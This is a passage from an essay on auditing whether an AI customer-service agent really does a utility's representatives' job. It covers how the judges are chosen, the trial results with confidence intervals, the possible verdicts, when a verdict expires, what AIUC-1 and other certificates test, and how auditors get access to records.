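Suitable judges are hard to find. The utility's representatives know its rules best, but their jobs may depend on the result. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to assess an expert's objectivity, and under its guidance there may be no adequate safeguard if the expert played a significant role in preparing the information under review. IAASB (2026) has amended its standards to reflect new ethics rules on external experts, for assurance work that begins on or after 15 December 2026. To avoid this conflict of interest, the auditor hires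 experienced staff from another utility and trains them in this one's rules. Two judges read each call. Each reading takes seven minutes, for a total of about 680 hours.

### Human help and results

Every contact in a household's group counts towards that group, even if a representative had to finish it. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and a task passes only if the whole range lies below two points.

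| Work | Share of hours | Contacts where people stepped in | Wrong answers, points above representatives | Repeat contacts, points above representatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine calls | 55% | 21% | 0.5 (−0.6 to 1.6) | 0.7 (−0.4 to 1.8) |
| Disputed bills and payment plans | 24% | 55% | 7 (3 to 11) | 12 (9 to 15) |
| Letters and missing readings | 21% | 100% | not applicable | not applicable |

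The agent passes on routine calls and clearly fails on disputed bills and payment plans. People stepped in on 42 per cent of all contacts, compared with the 5 per cent the claim allowed.

Human time on calls halved, but letters and missing readings take as long as before, and two employees now maintain the agent's instructions. Over the whole job, human time fell by about 20 per cent (20,700 of 101,600 minutes a month).

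Actors also made 300 staged leak calls to the agent and 300 to representatives, often mentioning the smell only in passing. The agent missed five and the representatives one. If both were equally likely to miss a report, the agent would still account for at least five of the six misses 11 per cent of the time (7 ÷ 64). The result is therefore good reason to worry, but it does not prove that the agent is worse.

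### Possible verdicts

An auditor needs more than "true" and "false":

- "Does the job" means that the system performs the whole job function, with results as good as people's and no more human help than the claim allows.
- "Does a stated part of it" means the same for named tasks, with their share of the working time.
- "Does it with stated human help" means that the results are good enough, but only with more help than the claim allows. The verdict gives the amount.
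- "Not shown" means that the evidence is missing or too weak to decide.
- "Shown not to" means that the evidence is good and the system failed.

Different parts of one job can get different verdicts, as they do here. The claim that the agent does the household representatives' job is false. From July to December it did their routine phone work, 55 per cent of the job by time, about as well as they did, with people stepping in on 21 per cent of those calls. It was worse at disputed bills and payment plans, and did not do the remaining work. For leak reports the verdict is "not shown". Because a missed leak can kill, the utility should treat that verdict as a failure, give leak reports their own number and have people answer it.

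Accountants have similar categories. If an error is both material and widespread, they give an adverse conclusion, as the auditor would on the utility's original claim. If they can't get enough evidence, they disclaim a conclusion, which is close to "not shown". A qualified conclusion accepts a claim except for a stated problem.

Some cases require judgement, such as the standard's example of a hospital emergency department that meets three of four value-for-money criteria and narrowly misses the fourth. The utility's case is easier because people intervened more than eight times as often as the claim allowed.

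### When a verdict expires

The verdict covers the agent together with the help it had. If the utility dismisses the contractor's reviewers or halves the number of representatives who take over difficult calls, the results may change even though the software has not. A new model, new instructions, a new tariff or an acquisition that brings in different customers can also change the results. Any of these changes should suspend the verdict for the tasks it affects until the auditor retests them.

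A verdict should also have an expiry date, since callers and their problems change gradually. A year is reasonable for most jobs, but six months is safer here because the utility's result on repeat contacts is close to the limit. The true gap could be as large as 1.8 points, and the limit is two. In a similar example in the standard, the criteria permit a 10 per cent error rate, a test finds 9 per cent, and the auditor may need to do more work. The utility should therefore keep the comparison group running after the audit.

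### What existing certificates test

A vendor may offer a certificate instead of an audit. The best-known scheme for AI agents is AIUC-1, which the start-up AIUC launched in 2025. Its requirements, as AIUC lists them, cover data leaks, attacks, harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised actions. Outside testers must check several of these at least every three months, including whether the agent makes things up and whether it misuses its software tools. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), written for Schellman, a firm that audits against the standard, says that most organisations need four to eight weeks. AIUC first helps the client find and close gaps, then runs the technical tests, and an audit follows.

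These tests would be useful to the utility, because an agent that invents a tariff gives wrong answers. But none of the requirements involves listing a job's tasks, counting human minutes or comparing the agent's results with people's. AIUC-1 also treats human review as a safeguard, so an agent could meet its requirements even if a person approved every answer. In an audit of whether the agent does the job, each approval would count as an intervention.

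The security specialist Lenny Zeltser raises a different concern in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor decides which agent to certify and picks the auditor, while AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance based on it. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would pay for losses on certified agents. AIUC itself says certification is not the same as assurance and should inform an institution's judgement, not replace it.

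Buyers will see the certificate more often, because the Cloud Security Alliance lets companies display it in its public registry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The standards body BSI also offers certification, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* promises evidence that agents are "reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". A buyer could easily take that to mean the agent can do a job.

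Other schemes are less relevant to whether an AI system performs its job in deployment. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage AI. Brown points out that a company with excellent paperwork can still use a biased hiring model. In China, CAICT, a state research institute, invited companies to join a first round of evaluations of AI customer-service platforms by June 2026. These evaluations focus on functions, interfaces and data security.

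There are still few accepted criteria for judging what AI systems do. Brown reports that the European audits of online platforms mostly covered procedures. Each audit firm had to work out its own criteria for the algorithms' behaviour from the text of the law. There is also no agreed way yet to decide how many answers to sample from a system whose answers vary. The utility's auditor therefore has to choose its own criteria and sampling rules, and publish them so that others can challenge them.

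### Do employers check people this strictly?

Employers hire representatives after an interview and a reference check, without a randomised trial. Requiring one for software can look like a double standard, and it could keep a cheaper and better service from customers.

But employers do check people, only gradually. In the utility's account of human time, supervisors used to spend about 24 seconds per contact checking representatives' work. Judging for the audit comes to about 20 seconds per call when spread over the 120,000 calls the agent takes in a year. The job analysis and the trial cost extra, though most of the trial's cost is paying representatives to answer calls that somebody has to answer anyway. A new recruit also handles a tiny share of the calls, while the agent takes four-fifths of all contacts on its first day. Deploying the agent is more like handing a whole department to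 an outside supplier, which few companies would do after one interview.

The objection is stronger for small employers and low-stakes jobs. A shop that uses an agent to confirm opening hours doesn't need an auditor. A law firm with too few cases to run a trial of its system could use staged review instead, as in the Utah pilots. Staged review would give a weaker verdict, and the firm's advertising should reflect that.

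### Will anyone grant access?

Vendors may refuse an audit because they have trade secrets to protect, and employers because they worry about customers' privacy and their own reputations. A company that expects a bad verdict has the most reason to refuse. An auditor can reduce the legitimate concerns by working on the utility's premises, removing names from transcripts and signing a confidentiality agreement. The audit doesn't require the model's weights or training data. Most of the evidence, such as calls, accounts and rosters, belongs to the employer, so a vendor's refusal blocks only part of the audit. Buyers can also write audit rights into the contract before signing it, when vendors are most willing to agree.

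If the utility refuses to provide records that the auditor needs to reach any conclusion, ISAE 3000 normally requires the auditor to turn down the work. An auditor who discovers the gap later can withdraw from the work or disclaim a conclusion. Either way the claim remains "not shown", though refusing access still helps a company that is content to keep advertising without proof.

Only the law can compel such a company to cooperate. The FTC's order against DoNotPay lets the agency require the company to produce records within ten days, interview willing employees and have its staff pose as customers. It took an investigation to reveal how much Presto relied on people to take orders.

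Journalists or consumer groups without such powers can still open accounts, call the agent a few hundred times and check the bills that follow. This is a fair test of common requests and shows how often the agent transfers a call. It would not have exposed Presto's remote workers, because customers at the drive-through heard only the software.
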